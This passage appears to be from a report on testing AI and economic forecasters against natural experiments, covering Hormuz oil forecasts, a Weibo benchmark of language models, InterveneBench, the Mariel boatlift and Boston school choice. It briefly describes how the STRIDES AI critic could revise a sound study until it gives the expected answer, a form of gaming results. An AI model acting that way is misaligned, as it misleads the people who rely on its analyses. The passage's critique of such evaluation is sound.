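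The economist Robin Brooks had been less worried than most. In March, Brooks forecast that oil would peak at $125 a barrel if the strait were seriously obstructed, as recalled in Brooks (2026), *Denouement to the Latest Oil Price Scare*. The forecast used the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much less oil people buy when the price rises. In an example with invented figures, oil starts at $70 a barrel and supply falls by 10%. With an elasticity of 0.2, a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 0.2%, so the price would rise by about 50%, to $105. With an elasticity of 0.1, the price would roughly double, to $140.

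The peak of $126 almost exactly matched Brooks's forecast, though it was a spike within a single day. The match may also be partly luck. Brooks's second explanation for the calm is that buyers drew on stockpiles or found oil elsewhere, as South Korea did in Canada. If that kept more oil flowing than the forecast assumed, demand was less flexible than Brooks thought, and the two errors cancelled out.

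Soon after the war began, the International Energy Agency authorised the release of a record 400 million barrels of oil from stockpiles. *Fueling Inflation Risks* (2026) uses this release as the starting point for a worst-case analysis. Spread over 100 days, the release would supply 4 million barrels a day, a fifth of what had passed through the strait. China also cut its imports, which left more oil for other countries.

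Whether a forecast should include these responses depends on the question. If a government asks what the closure will do to its economy, other governments' reactions are part of the effect, and an advisor that ignored them made a mistake. If it asks how much damage a given loss of oil would do, the released barrels made the actual loss smaller than the one it asked about, so the mild outcome is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy.

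The responses also couldn't have continued indefinitely. Bousso (2026) wrote in June, in *Is Hindsight 20/20?*, that world stocks were nearing dangerously low levels when the strait reopened, so the fifth month of a full closure could have done much more harm than the first.

The boom in AI investment also makes the effect of the closure harder to measure. Companies were spending heavily on data centres in 2026 and would have done so with the strait open. That spending could hide a loss from the closure and make an advisor's correct forecast of the loss look like a false alarm.

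### A closure that no one had assumed

Most of these estimates depend on how long the strait stays closed, and the actual disruption doesn't match any of the assumed lengths. In the Dallas projections, a closure of three quarters instead of two raises the loss outside the United States from 0.2% to 0.8%. Judging by visible ship traffic, the strait has been nearly closed for about three quarters, apart from a partial recovery in June. The disruption has been much smaller when measured in barrels of oil. As a rough guess, nine-tenths of the oil was missing for three and a half months and a third of it for the next five and a half, which is equivalent to about five months of full closure, or less than two quarters. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the outcome could therefore choose between two forecasts that differ fourfold.

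The scenarios in Golden and colleagues' study also don't match what happened. They combine a short or long closure with contained or spreading conflict, but none has the strait close, partly reopen and then fill with tankers sailing unseen. The oil price can't show which scenario came closest, either. One model predicted price rises of 48% to 61% across the scenarios, with the smallest rise in the most destructive one.

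A fairer test would rerun each model with the amount of oil that actually got through and score the new result. Golden and colleagues' system suits this test because it records every assumption behind every figure. Those records also help catch errors. One run estimated the loss of world output at 15.7%, which the system flagged as an outlier, and a rerun gave 0.157%.

Rerunning the model with the actual length of the closure excuses the advisor for getting that length wrong. That is reasonable if the client specified the length, but if the advisor chose it, the client relied on that choice too, and the original forecast should also count. The model itself has to stay as it was in the spring, because an advisor who can adjust it after seeing the outcome could make almost any model fit.

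## Rule changes on Weibo: AI forecasts scored against an estimated counterfactual

*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked four language models how five rule changes would affect the fact-checking feature on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. The test was smaller than the Hormuz test, and it scored answers against an estimate of what would have happened without each change, rather than on whether events happened. The best model answered two-thirds of the questions correctly, and the average human forecaster answered half. But the answer key is too weak to show that the model understood what the changes caused.

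### Five changes, forty questions

Weibo users can attach a note to someone else's post to correct it or add context. Weibo reviews the notes itself and decides which to display, while X, which has a similar feature, uses ratings from other contributors to decide.

Fan and colleagues collected public posts about the feature from August 2023 to July 2026, including 42,853 notes. For each rule change, they tracked four daily measures: notes submitted, people submitting them, notes on display, and engagement (based on likes, comments and reposts). They looked at the first 14 days after the change and at days 29 to 90. This gave 40 questions, each with "increase", "stable" or "decrease" as the answer. The table shows the number of correct answers for each change.

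| Date | Change | Increase | Stable | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 7, 2023 | More users can write notes, and a post can carry several | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Dec 20, 2023 | Writers get feedback on approval, and notes get more exposure | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Apr 23, 2024 | Weibo updates its description of the rules | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| May 7, 2025 | Weibo pays 5 to 50 yuan for eligible approved notes | 6 | 1 | 1 |
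| Oct 14, 2025 | Companies can post labelled responses, and users can reuse existing posts more widely | 2 | 2 | 4 |

### Projecting the platform without the change

Weibo changed the rules for the whole platform at once, so there was no unexposed group. The team instead used the days before each change to project how activity would have continued without it, a design called an interrupted time series.

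A companion study by an overlapping team, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, applies the same kind of projection to the payment rule and explains it in more detail. For counts, such as the number of notes, the regression is:

√(daily count + 3/8) = starting level + trend × time + weekday effect + error

The square root keeps busy periods from dominating the fit. Each day's error depends partly on the previous day's, because busy days tend to cluster. The regression is Bayesian, so it produces thousands of plausible continuations instead of a single line. The middle of these is the projection, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

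In the 90 days before the payments began, the archive contains about 17 notes a day. The projection for the next 90 days was 32 a day, and the actual figure was 77. Attributing the whole rise from 17 to the payments would give an effect of 350%, but the actual figure was 140% above the projection, with a 90% range of 85% to 220%.

Fan and colleagues labeled each gap between actual and projected activity. If average activity was within 20% of the projection, the correct answer was "stable". All the forecasters, including 12 people who knew the feature well, saw the text of the rule change, recent averages and up to 90 days of earlier data, but nothing from after the change.

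### How the forecasters did

| Forecaster | Days 1–14 | Days 29–90 | All 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% | 63% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| Average of 12 people | 51% | 49% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6 | 53% | 25% | 39% |

Qwen did no better than answering "increase" every time, which would have scored 40%. The human figure is the average of 12 individual scores, and a pooled human forecast might have done better.

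GPT-6 Astra's training data may also have helped it, because the last period the questions cover ended in January 2026, before the model's knowledge cutoff. The answer key didn't exist by then, but the training data could have included text about how the payments were going.

In a second task, Fan and colleagues asked the language models for daily forecasts. Each model proposed how simulated contributors would behave. The team adjusted the simulation to fit the first 10 or 30 days after the change, then ran it forward for another 20 or 60 days. The forecasts hardly tracked the daily fluctuations, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.16.

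That result is less bad than it looks for someone who only needs to know the average level, because the simulation produces smooth curves and real daily counts fluctuate. It also doesn't test causal forecasts, because the team compared the simulation with actual activity rather than with the gap between actual and projected activity, and the simulation had already used data from after the change.

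### Less evidence than forty questions suggest

The 40 answers are closely related. People who submit notes are also counted as contributors, so those two measures have the same label in 8 of 10 cases. A forecaster who made only five judgements, picking the best single answer for each rule change and giving it to all eight questions about that change, would get 28 of 40 (70%) right, slightly better than Astra.

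Astra's lead over the average person was 17 percentage points. The first rule change alone could produce a lead that big, since seven of its eight answers are "increase" and seven questions make up 17.5 points of the score. The standard error of Astra's score would be about 7 points if all 40 questions were independent, and about 21 if Astra got the eight questions about each change either all right or all wrong. The actual standard error is somewhere in between, but five rule changes are too few to establish that Astra forecasts better than people do.

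Two of the five events also overlap. Weibo made its second change 43 days after the first, so 47 of the 62 days in the first change's later period came after both. The "before" data for the second change's projection also include the surge that followed the first. If that surge was fading anyway, a projection that extends the surge would make the second change look harmful.

### What else happened at the same time

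A projection from earlier data assumes that nothing else affected the outcome when the rule changed. That assumption would fail if a big news story full of false rumours brought in more notes at the same time. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) explains that a comparison group would relax the assumption, but the Weibo study doesn't have one.

Weibo also chose when to change its rules. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* treats single-group results as rarely unambiguous, partly because reforms often follow a publicised incident and are introduced several at a time. If Weibo introduced payments because contributions were flagging, or promoted the feature heavily that month, the projection would not account for that. The timing of these rule changes is therefore much less exogenous than that of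 the Los Angeles strike.

The April 2024 event shows how this can penalise a sensible advisor. Weibo updated a help page, and Fan and colleagues couldn't verify when the rules it describes took effect. An advisor might reasonably expect the update to change little. But answering "stable" to all eight questions would get only three right, because submissions and contributors fell well below the projection in both periods. The help page may have driven people away, but another cause is more plausible. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their records can't establish what the policies caused.

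Weibo could have produced a much better benchmark for the forecasts by first offering payments to a random half of users. The benchmark would still be imperfect, because Weibo pays only for the first approved note on a post, so users offered payment might crowd out the others.

### Two answer keys for one rule

The two studies seem to disagree about whether payments increased the number of notes on display. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, the number rose briefly, then fell back, and was 16.5% below the projection over the full 90 days. Fan and colleagues' key appears to give "increase" for both periods.

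The number of displayed notes rose from 2.3 a day to 5.5, but Lin and colleagues had extended an upward trend to project 6.6 a day without any payments. A flatter trend, perhaps from a different stretch of earlier data, could turn this shortfall into a large increase. An advisor that answered "increase" for the later period would then be right under the flatter trend and wrong under Lin and colleagues' projection, even though both come from the same archive.

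Part of the upward trend may not be real. The researchers could only see which notes were on display when they collected the data, and by then about a third of all notes were on posts that were no longer accessible. Older posts have had longer to disappear, so the early counts are probably too low.

The archive also misses most notes. Weibo said in May 2025 that it received about 200 a day, but the archive, which relies on a hashtag and similar markers, has about 17 a day for the preceding three months. If the payments changed how often people used the hashtag, the estimated effect on submissions would be wrong.

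### Just inside or just outside 20%

Fan and colleagues chose the 20% threshold after checking how many answers of each kind it would produce. They disclose this, and there is no sign that they chose it to favor a model. A balanced answer key makes it harder for a model to score well by giving the same answer every time. But the threshold isn't based on how large a change would matter to Weibo, and a different threshold would have changed some of the correct answers.

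Suppose the projection is 20 notes a day (an invented figure). One advisor expects the rule to add 19% and answers "stable", while another expects it to add 150% and answers "increase". If the platform then gets 23.8 notes a day, the gap is 19% and the first advisor is right. If it gets 24.2, the gap is 21% and the second advisor is right, despite overestimating the effect by 129 percentage points. With 24.2 notes, the squared error would be 4 for the first advisor and 16,641 for the second.

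Small changes in the projection matter just as much. Under the 20% rule, the 16.5% shortfall in displayed notes that Lin and colleagues reported would count as "stable". If the projection had been 7.0 notes a day instead of 6.6, the same outcome would count as a "decrease".

The projection is far less precise than that. The 90% range for the gap runs from −38% to +19%, which implies a standard error of about 17 points. With errors that large, a rule change that had no effect would still get the label "increase" or "decrease" about one time in four.

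The real error rate may be higher. Lin and colleagues repeated their analysis for 19 earlier dates, as if the payments had begun then. For 13 of them, the number of displayed notes differed from the projection by at least 16.5%. That is about twice as many as a standard error of 17 points implies, although the 19 periods overlap heavily and some include the April 2024 update.

Some labels are more reliable. The payment rule's effects on submissions and contributors were larger than those for any of the 19 earlier dates, so an advisor that forecast an increase in both deserves credit. When Lin and colleagues tested the method on quiet periods, its 90% ranges also performed well for forecasts of up to 30 days. The labels for the first two weeks are therefore probably more reliable than those for days 29 to 90.

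It would be better to ask each advisor for a number and score its squared error, adjusted for the uncertainty in the estimate, as Vivalt did with trials. That would remove the sharp cutoff at 20%, but not the bias from a bad projection.

### Can an AI build the answer key?

Building an answer key takes expert time, but AI can do part of the work. In the Weibo study, a small language model sorted the posts into notes and other material with about 90% accuracy, though choosing a design that isolates a causal effect is harder.

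In *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do that. For each of 744 published policy studies, they gave each model a description of the policy, its aim, the place and period, and the available data. The model had to pick one of five methods, including difference-in-differences, instrumental variables and synthetic control. It also had to define the exposed and unexposed groups, name the variables and predict the direction of the effect. Another AI model graded the answers against the published study's design.

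The main results cover only the 74 studies published in 2025, to limit leakage. GPT-5.1 did best of the 12 models, with an overall score of 0.578 out of 1, but it chose the published method only 49% of the time. Difference-in-differences was the published method in 42 of the 74 studies, so always choosing it would have matched 57% of the time, a higher rate than any model achieved when working alone.

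The comparison is a little unfair, because more than one method can suit a policy and only the published one counts as correct. The models tested are also well behind today's best. But even a high score wouldn't show that a model can estimate an effect accurately, because the benchmark doesn't test that. The five methods also don't include the projection used in the Weibo study, so a model couldn't have chosen it.

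Choosing the wrong study design can reverse the assessment of an advisor. With Goolsbee and Syverson's pandemic data, an AI that chose the simple analysis over the border comparison would have rated a forecast of a 50% drop in visits as excellent.

Shi and colleagues also built a system called STRIDES, in which several AI agents propose a theory, design a study, try it on invented data and criticise the result. STRIDES raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665. It is unclear how much it improved the choice of method, because the accuracy is 51.5% in one of the paper's tables and 70% (52 of 74 choices correct) in another.

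The critic in STRIDES checks for statistical faults, which is useful, but it also flags results that contradict the agents' starting theory and can send the design back for revision. This would be dangerous in a system that builds answer keys, because with real data the system could revise a sound study until it gave the expected answer. An advisor built on the same model would probably predict that answer too, so its forecasts would tend to match the key even when both were wrong.

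## Choosing which shocks count

Even if every answer key is sound, an advisor's record can mislead because somebody chooses which shocks to include, and a little selection is enough to make a useless advisor look perfect.

Suppose an advisor tosses a coin to guess whether each of 20 shocks will raise or lower some outcome. The advisor has a 98% chance of being right at least six times. If its maker publishes six of the hits and leaves out the other 14 shocks, customers see a perfect record that is no evidence of skill. If the maker had named six shocks beforehand, the advisor would have had a 1 in 64 chance of guessing all six correctly.

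Critics can select misses in the same way. The coin-tosser has a 96% chance of getting at least six out of 20 right and at least six wrong, so its maker could nearly always publish a list of six hits and a critic a list of six misses. A good advisor is harder to discredit, but one that is right 80% of the time still has about a 20% chance of missing six or more out of 20.

A company that registers its forecasts in advance can still report its results selectively. It could enter 64 versions of its advisor under different names, one for each possible pattern of rises and falls across six shocks. One version would get all six right, and the company could advertise only that one.

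Selection can also happen without bad faith. Researchers and journals prefer striking results, so researchers may never estimate the effect of a shock that seems to have done nothing. In an invented example, ten of 20 shocks cut output by 10% and the other ten have no effect. Economists publish accurate estimates for all ten harmful shocks but for only two of the harmless ones. On these 12, an advisor that always forecasts a 10% fall has a mean squared error of 17, and one that always forecasts a 5% fall has an error of 25. On all 20 shocks, the first advisor's error is 50 and the second's is still 25. Selective publication therefore favors advisors that predict large effects.

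### One boatlift, opposite verdicts

An organiser who has chosen the shocks still has to decide whose estimates to use. The Mariel boatlift shows how much this choice can matter.

In April 1980, Fidel Castro announced that Cubans could leave from the port of Mariel, and about 125,000 of them reached Florida by October. Castro wasn't responding to wages in Miami, where most of them settled, so economists treat the boatlift as close to an exogenous shock. In 1990, David Card compared Miami with similar cities and found that the wages of workers already in Miami had not fallen.

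Nearly three decades later, Borjas argued in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* that economists should look at the workers who competed most directly with the arrivals. About 60% of the Cubans had not finished high school. They increased Miami's workforce by about 8%, but the number of high school dropouts in it by about 18%. Borjas found that wages fell by 10% to 30% among non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59 without a diploma. The survey he used covered only about 20 such men in Miami each year.

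Peri and Yasenov (2015), in *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave*, used a broader group of dropouts and found no significant difference between Miami and a synthetic control. They attribute Borjas's result to small samples and measurement error. Borjas replies that their sample is faulty because it includes pupils aged 16 to 18, most of whom count as dropouts only because they haven't graduated yet, and non-Cuban Hispanics, many of whom arrived after 1980.

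*The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves* (Clemens and Hunt, 2019) offers another explanation. The share of Black men in the small Miami sample rose sharply around the time of the boatlift, for reasons unrelated to it. Black men earned less on average than white men, so the average wage in the sample would have fallen even if nobody's pay had changed.

Borjas (2017), in *Still More on Mariel*, answered an earlier version of this criticism by adjusting wages for race. The adjustment reduced the estimated fall in Miami wages relative to all other cities in 1984–86 from about 32% to about 22% in the survey's March file, his main data source. A second file from the same survey showed a fall of only about 4% for those years, which could easily be chance, but clearer falls in the years just before and after.

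Borjas concedes that researchers can influence the answer by choosing which cities to compare with Miami. A synthetic control doesn't fully prevent this, since researchers still pick the variables used to build it. To address this, he compared Miami with every possible group of four cities from the 43 others in the survey and showed the results of all 123,410 comparisons.

| Survey file, adjusted for race | Median wage effect | Middle 95% of comparisons |
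|---|---|---|
| March file | about −18% | −25% to −8% |
| Second file | about −5% | −10% to −1% |

This is a good way to keep the researcher from choosing the cities. But the two ranges barely overlap, so the choice of file affects the answer more than the choice of cities does. The exercise also keeps Borjas's choice of workers, which Peri and Yasenov dispute.

Suppose one advisor forecast a 20% fall in dropouts' wages and another forecast no change. The first is closer if the organiser uses the March file, and the second is closer if the organiser uses the other file or Peri and Yasenov's estimate. A fair organiser would probably say that this shock can't separate the two forecasts, but one who favored an advisor could cite a respectable paper to declare that advisor the winner.

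### Selective reporting

The Mariel dispute is unusual because several teams published their answers. More often, a reader sees one estimate and doesn't know how many others the researchers tried. Economists call it p-hacking when researchers keep changing an analysis until the result is statistically significant.

Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020), in *Methods Matter*, looked for signs of selective reporting in more than 21,000 tests from 25 leading economics journals. If researchers report everything, results shouldn't pile up just past the threshold for significance. The problem was worst in studies using instrumental variables, followed by difference-in-differences, and much less severe in randomised trials and regression discontinuity designs. Brodeur and colleagues found in an earlier version that almost 25% of claims of marginally significant results in instrumental-variable papers were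 misleading. The five most prestigious journals did no better than the rest, and the problem wasn't shrinking over time.

This is a problem for scoring advisors, because many estimates of a shock's effects come from the two weakest methods. Regression discontinuity in time may not deserve the good marks given to regression discontinuity in general. In many published economics studies that use regression discontinuity, a fixed rule such as a test score cutoff decides who is exposed, whereas a researcher studying a strike has to choose how many days to include and how to model the trend.

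#### Reusing one shock for many outcomes

Researchers can also be selective as a group, even if none of them does anything wrong. Once someone finds a good natural experiment, others use it to study new outcomes. If a law had no effect and 20 teams each tested a different, unrelated outcome at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one would find a significant effect would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

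Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, examined two natural experiments that finance researchers have used heavily, including a series of US state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Using these laws, researchers had studied 114 outcomes and reported significant effects on 73. After correction for the number of tests, only 28 remained significant.

The other was a trial called Regulation SHO, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission relaxed limits on short selling for some shares. Researchers have used it to examine more than 400 variables, and many of those findings also failed the correction. Random assignment doesn't protect against this problem, because chance can still produce a difference in one of 400 outcomes.

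Heath and colleagues also simulated the problem with 293 real measures of companies and their shares. When a simulated law truly affected ten of them, researchers would find those ten effects and about 25 false ones. As a rule of thumb, Heath and colleagues suggest that a new estimate should be at least 2.5 standard errors from zero if there are five earlier findings from the same experiment, and 3.0 if there are 20, compared with the usual threshold of about 2.

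The correction helps readers decide what to believe, but it doesn't fix a scoring exercise that includes only outcomes with significant estimates. Suppose the true effect is zero and an advisor correctly forecasts zero. The estimate will be significant only when the chance error is large, so the average squared error of the significant estimates is about 5.6 times SE². The scoring rule subtracts SE², which still leaves the perfect forecast with an average penalty of about 4.6 times SE².

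A stricter threshold would increase the penalty, because only the largest errors would pass it. The organiser should instead name the outcome beforehand and score it whether or not the estimate is significant.

#### Rain changes too many things

Reusing a shock can also expose a flaw in earlier studies. Economists often use rainfall as an instrumental variable because villagers can't control the weather. For example, they compare years of good and bad rain in farming regions to estimate how poverty affects civil war. This method works only if rain affects fighting through people's incomes and in no other way.

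That is doubtful, because rain has many other effects. According to a World Bank blog post, a wet season in Zambia can cut off whole districts for months, and bad weather makes it harder for large groups to gather. The economist Heather Sarsons checked Indian districts downstream from dams, where incomes depend much less on rain, and found that rain still predicted conflict, according to a Harvard blog.

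Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, used the whole literature as a check of this kind. Each study that links rain to something new suggests another way rain might affect the outcomes that other studies measure. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to weather. Many of the alternative routes are strong enough to overturn published results.

Rain can also mislead because neighbouring places get similar rain and often have similar trends in other things, so rain can appear related to those things by coincidence. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) shows with simulations that standard tests can find an effect where none exists up to 99% of the time. It also describes a useful check for studies of how rain affects voter turnout, which is to repeat the analysis with rain from non-election days.

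A shock may qualify for one question and not for another. An organiser can use a storm to score a forecast of the storm's overall effect on sales, since every way it affected sales counts towards the answer. It is hard to use the same storm to score a forecast of how lower farm incomes affected sales, because the storm may also have affected sales in other ways.

#### More than 20 methods, one dataset

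The last choice is the statistical method. In *Benchmarking Estimators for Natural Experiments*, Witter and Musco (2024) applied more than 20 established methods to data from a nonprofit that helps young children learn to read. The methods gave inconsistent results on whether the nonprofit's programme worked.

Witter and Musco compared methods on a benchmark with invented outcomes, so they knew the true effect. Doubly robust methods generally did best, often by a very wide margin. These combine a model of the outcome with a model of who gets the treatment, and typically need only one of the two to be right. The result is a reason to prefer them, but the ranking depends on how closely the invented outcomes resemble real ones. An organiser who picks a method after seeing the forecasts could choose from more than 20 estimates to score them against.

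### Whether a shock resembles a policy

Even an organiser who avoids all of these problems can only use shocks whose effects economists can measure. These shocks tend to be local, brief and unexpected, whereas government policies are often national, permanent and announced a year ahead. An advisor could therefore have an excellent record on shocks and still give poor advice about policy.

If Borjas is right, the wages of Miami's high school dropouts fell sharply after the Mariel boatlift, though by his own figures they had fully recovered by 1990. An advisor that forecast a large fall would then have been correct about the first years after a sudden arrival. Its score on this case would be little help to a government planning a steady increase in immigration that lets businesses prepare.

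More fundamentally, Hennessy and Strebulaev argue in *Natural Experiment Policy Evaluation* that even a perfectly random change in policy can give the wrong answer, because people respond to the policy they expect in future as well as to the current one.

An invented example shows how. A government pays firms a subsidy of $100 a year for each worker, and firms hire in proportion to the total subsidy they expect, counting each later year at 90% of the year before. If the subsidy is permanent, it is worth $1,000 compared with never having one. Now suppose the government tosses weighted coins, so that each year there is a 20% chance that it switches the subsidy on if it is off, or off if it is on. Let D be the difference in expected value between having the subsidy today and not having it:

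D = 100 + 0.9 × (1 − 2 × 0.2) × D

The solution is D = 100/0.46, or about $217. A researcher who compares hiring before and after a random switch will therefore find only about 22% of the effect of a permanent subsidy. The researcher has measured the response correctly, but it is smaller because firms expected to lose the subsidy.

With three or more possible policies, the response can even have the wrong sign. Suppose firms expect the full subsidy to start next year and stay, which is worth $900 to them today. The government unexpectedly introduces a permanent half subsidy instead, worth $500. Firms then hire less because the subsidy is worth less than they expected, even though subsidies increase hiring.

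Hennessy and Strebulaev also explain that natural experiments work when policy changes are rare, because people then treat each change as nearly permanent. In the example, a 1% yearly chance of a switch makes D about $847, or 85% of the permanent effect. More generally, the measured response equals the causal effect if people expect future policy changes to average out to zero. When that condition fails, researchers who know how the government sets the policy can correct the estimate.

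The criticism therefore limits what we can conclude from a shock, but it doesn't invalidate the score, since a strike is still a fair test of a forecast about that strike.

Defenders of natural experiments also question the usual alternative, in which economists predict a new policy's effect by building a model of how people decide and simulating the policy in it. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke objected in 2010 that nobody had shown such simulations to be accurate. In *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, Pathak and Shi (2018) agree that the simulations are rarely checked against what happened, and they carried out such a check on a policy that was both announced and lasting.

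### Boston's school-choice reform

Boston lets families rank public schools, and an algorithm assigns children using those rankings, priorities for groups such as siblings, and a lottery. Until 2013, the city had three large zones, and families chose mostly within their own. City leaders wanted children to attend schools closer to home. They asked Pathak and Shi to forecast the effects of several plans, and used their report to help choose one that gives each family a list of schools based on its address. For a typical applicant to the younger of two kindergarten grades, the reform removed 16 schools from the list, added three and kept nine.

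In January 2014, before the first rankings under the new plan were available, the economists Pathak and Shi published their forecasts in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I*. They forecast three outcomes for each of 14 neighbourhoods: a child's chance of getting into a highly rated school if the family wanted one, the distance to school, and the number of children left without a place.

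Their main model gives each school a score for each family:

score = school's general appeal + weighted sum of distance, siblings at the school and other factors + random taste

They estimated the weights from earlier rankings, predicted who would apply, and simulated the lottery 1,000 times. For comparison, they tested a simple rule that needs no estimation. It assumes that families look first for the child's current school or a sibling's school, then for a suitable language programme, then for the best-rated school, and break ties by distance.

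The table shows the errors, combined across neighbourhoods. K1 is the younger grade, and K2 is the year when school becomes compulsory. The last two columns show how each method would have done if Pathak and Shi had known who would apply.

| Outcome | Model | Simple rule | Model, actual applicants | Simple rule, actual applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a highly rated school, K1 (points) | 13 | 26 | 5 | 22 |
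| Chance of a highly rated school, K2 (points) | 15 | 13 | 12 | 22 |
| Children without a place, K1 | 22 | 30 | 7 | 8 |
| Children without a place, K2 | 41 | 34 | 14 | 15 |

The model clearly outperformed the simple rule for K1, but the simple rule was slightly better on both K2 outcomes. Pathak and Shi had predicted that the model would do better throughout, and they reported that it didn't.

Most of the error came from the forecast of who would apply. In K2, 2,051 children were already enrolled and moving up a grade, while the forecast was 1,482. The share of applicants eligible for programmes for English learners was 14.6%, about half the forecast, because another office had changed the language test. Given the actual applicants, the model predicts every outcome better than the rule does. The rule's error on access to good K2 schools rises from 13 to 22 points, so it had done well only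 because two mistakes cancelled out. An organiser who looked only at the original K2 scores would have picked the rule, even though it describes how families choose less accurately than the model.

The case also shows why forecasts made in advance are better evidence than tests on old data. Before the reform, Pathak and Shi checked their methods by using 2012 data to predict 2013. On access to good K2 schools, the model's error was 5 points and the rule's was 31. In the real test a year later, the model's error was 15 points and the rule's was 13. The model's 95% ranges contained the actual figure in every neighbourhood in the check, but in only 36% of neighbourhoods after the reform.

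The Boston reform is only a partial test of causal forecasts, though. Pathak and Shi could check their predictions for the plan the city adopted, but nobody knows what families would have chosen under the other plans. To judge how well the forecasts ranked the plans, they re-estimated the model with post-reform data and used its results as the standard. The original forecasts ranked the wrong plan higher in 16% of the comparisons, and the simple rule did so in 32%. Those figures favor the model partly because the standard came from the same kind of model.

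Like the economists in the German gas debate, they graded themselves. But they had published their models and outcomes before the result was known, which left them much less room to choose a flattering comparison.

Tests like this are very rare. Pathak and Shi knew of only one earlier case in which economists published such a model's forecasts of a policy and then checked them. In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden and colleagues forecast how many people would use BART, San Francisco's new rail system. McFadden, quoted in a 2017 draft by Pathak and Shi, says the forecasts were quite accurate but adds, "We were lucky to be so accurate". A single case isn't enough to tell whether the accuracy came from luck or skill.

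### Safeguards and their costs

An organiser who wants a fair record should first write a rule for which events qualify. It might cover every strike in the next three years that stops at least half of a large city's transit for two weekdays, if hourly traffic data are public. The rule has to refer to the shock and not to its effect, because admitting only strikes that caused serious jams would bring back the selection bias the rule is meant to prevent. The organiser should also either not know which kinds of event suit which advisor or let all the advisors' makers agree on the rule.

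The drawback of writing the rule in advance is that it will include dull events and miss extraordinary ones. Few people would have written a rule that covered the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which is the sort of event governments most want advice about.

Each advisor then has to submit a single entry before anyone knows the outcome, and all entries are listed publicly. This is easy for a planned reform. For a surprise, the organiser can collect standing forecasts in advance, such as what a transit strike would do to traffic in each of 50 cities, or ask for forecasts within hours of the event. Standing forecasts can't take account of the details of the event, while hurried ones may be influenced by early reports of the damage. Either way, each model has to be kept unchanged after it makes its forecast, so the test may score a model that nobody uses any more.

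The economists who estimate the effect shouldn't see the forecasts. Vivalt took a similar precaution when matching forecasts to trial results. The forecasts have to stay sealed until the estimates are finished, which can take years, and a government that uses them in the meantime risks a leak. Sealing them would also have been impossible in Germany in 2022, where the forecasts were part of a public argument.

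The organiser also has to report on every eligible shock, including those with small effects, so that neither the advisors' makers nor their critics can drop awkward cases. This is expensive, because somebody has to pay economists to study events that no journal editor would find interesting. The organiser should still list any shock whose effects nobody could estimate, and explain why. If ten of 30 shocks drop out this way, readers need to know whether they were the ones on which the advisors disagreed most.

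Finally, the organiser needs a plan that fixes the outcome, period, comparison group and statistical method for the estimate. As the Italian and Chilean cases showed, the choice of outcome and period alone can determine which forecast wins. If the plan turns out to be wrong, for instance because a flood hits the comparison city in the week of the strike, the economists should be free to depart from it, but should report both the planned and the revised estimates.

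Instead of using a single plan, the economists could follow Borjas's approach, running every reasonable analysis and reporting how often the results support each advisor. This would have shown at once that the boatlift couldn't show which advisor was right. But it gives a poor comparison as much weight as a good one, and someone still has to decide which analyses are reasonable.

### How many shocks are enough

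These safeguards remove bias but not luck, and getting rid of luck takes a lot of shocks. For each shock, take the difference between two advisors' scores. Suppose the average difference is 0.2 of its standard deviation, which means that the better advisor's lead is small compared with how much the difference varies from shock to shock. To have an 80% chance of detecting that lead with a test at the 5% level, the organiser needs

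n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.2)² = 14² = 196 independent shocks

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the lead. With 20 shocks, that chance is only about 14%. A larger lead takes far fewer shocks to detect, about 31 if it is half a standard deviation and about eight if it is a full standard deviation.

The shocks also have to be independent. The organiser needs 2.2 times as many shocks, or about 431, if they come in groups of five that share a cause, such as one storm that blacks out five cities, and the score differences within a group are correlated at 0.3. Asking several questions about each shock, as in the Weibo study, helps much less than adding shocks.

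Fewer shocks are needed when their effects are estimated more precisely. If half of the variance in the score differences comes from chance error in the estimated effects, removing that error would cut the number of shocks needed from 196 to 98. An organiser with a fixed budget might therefore do better to measure 100 shocks well than to measure 200 poorly.

At ten eligible shocks a year, collecting 196 would take almost 20 years, and both advisors would be obsolete before then. Organisers could reach that number sooner by using frequent events such as software outages and one-day strikes. But these shocks least resemble a lasting policy, so a record built from them would be statistically convincing and only loosely related to what a government wants to know. The sample of large, rare shocks will stay small, and a single result should change anyone's opinion of an advisor only slightly unless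 the two advisors' forecasts were very far apart.
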